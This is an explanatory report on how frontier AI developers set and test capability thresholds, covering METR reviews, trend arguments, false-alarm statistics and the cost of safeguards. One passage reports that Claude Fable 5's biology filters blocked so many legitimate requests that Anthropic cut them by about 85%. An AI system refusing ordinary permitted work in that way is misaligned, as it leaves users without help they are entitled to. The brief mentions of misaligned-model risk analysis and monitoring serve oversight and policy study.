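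METR reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, using five tasks. It examined whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR (2026) notes that the review was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so it does not confirm that the model is below the company's threshold.

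METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of its strong results in the training contest and what Anthropic reported. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Anthropic didn't pay for the reviews of Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, but it could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

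Internal evidence can show things that no benchmark can, such as whether a company's research has sped up, but outsiders can't easily check it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much more access than earlier reviewers had. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions mattered, but it reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice among them.

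Surveys of staff have a similar problem. When Anthropic's tests for automating research became too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could do the job of an entry-level colleague. They said no. They know the job well, but they work for the company that wanted to release the model.

Evaluators can also use trends as a substitute for an upper limit. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a critical review, describes how Anthropic did this with the model's score on the company's own capability index. The score was in line with the recent trend, which suggested that the model was not a much bigger advance than its predecessors. The review regards this approach as tolerable from a company acting in good faith, but not as a basis for regulation.

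A model that fits the trend is unsurprising, but it may still be above a fixed threshold. If the time horizon doubles every four months, models that stay on trend will have a horizon eight times as long after a year, and one will eventually cross any fixed threshold. Evaluators can extend the trend to estimate when that should happen, but the trend is misleading if they treat "on trend" as a reason to do nothing.

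The disagreement over Mythos 5.2 is partly about this kind of evidence. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for accelerating AI research. Mowshowitz objects, citing METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is already about 1.9 times as fast. Better tests of the model alone wouldn't resolve the dispute, because the two sides also disagree about how to measure the acceleration and how much of it to attribute to AI.

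### False alarms and late warnings

An early threshold will sometimes trigger safeguards that a model doesn't need. How often this happens depends on both the threshold and the number of runs. Suppose evaluators want to catch any model that succeeds on the alert task at least 10% of the time, and they trigger safeguards if even one of 29 runs succeeds. They will catch a model with a 10% success rate 95% of the time, but they will also trigger safeguards for 77% of models with a 5% success rate and 25% of models with a 1% rate.

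With 200 runs and an alarm at 13 successes, a developer would catch a model with a 10% success rate 97% of the time. The false alarm rate would fall to 20% for a model with a 5% success rate and to almost zero for one with a 1% success rate. More testing therefore lets a developer avoid many false alarms without accepting a later warning. At $85 a run, the extra 171 runs would cost about $14,500, which is very little compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model.

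Strengthening safeguards can require substantial computation and delay training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the additional computation for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI did this on preliminary evidence, before it knew whether Astra had crossed the threshold.

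Anthropic acknowledges that its wider safety margin for cybersecurity also blocks some harmless work. Much of that work is defensive, since the people who repair software need the same skills as those who attack it. In biology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the restrictions on Claude Fable 5 stopped so many legitimate requests that Anthropic cut the number of blocks by about 85%. It kept the restrictions on work that could be used for good or harm, such as virology and toxicology.

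That episode is better evidence that the filter was too crude than that the threshold was too early, though people who object to early thresholds often have such cases in mind. Anthropic could remove most of the blocks without deciding that the model was less dangerous than it had thought. The more precisely a safeguard picks out dangerous requests, the less harm a false alarm does, and the earlier a developer can reasonably set the threshold.

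The case for accepting false alarms is that the harm from a late warning may be irreversible. A company can lift a needless restriction within a day of noticing it, but it can't recall a model whose weights are public or stolen, or undo an attack. Suppose a month of unnecessary safeguards costs $10 million, and a month without necessary ones causes $1 billion of expected damage. The safeguards are then worth having if the chance that the model needs them exceeds about 1%. Nobody knows the damage figure well, but even if it were a tenth as large, the break-even probability would stay below 10%.

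The possibility of sudden gains strengthens this case. Anthropic's August risk report notes that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and lists this as one limitation of its analysis of misaligned models. If a single training run can take an attack from almost never working to usually working, an alert threshold on the whole task will give no warning, however low the developer sets it.

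Too many alarms can also teach people to ignore them. A developer can reduce this danger by keeping the first response limited. Crossing an alert threshold might lead only to more frequent tests and an immediate start on the safeguards, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, without users noticing any change. The developer would impose restrictions only if the further tests failed to show that the model was below the capability threshold.

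With a graded response, there is a risk that each alert leads to more tests without ever settling whether the model has crossed the capability threshold. This risk is realistic because even METR's hardest tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on the capabilities of the Mythos models it reviewed. A developer can guard against it by setting a deadline when an alert occurs. If nobody has shown by then that the model is below the threshold, the developer treats it as above.
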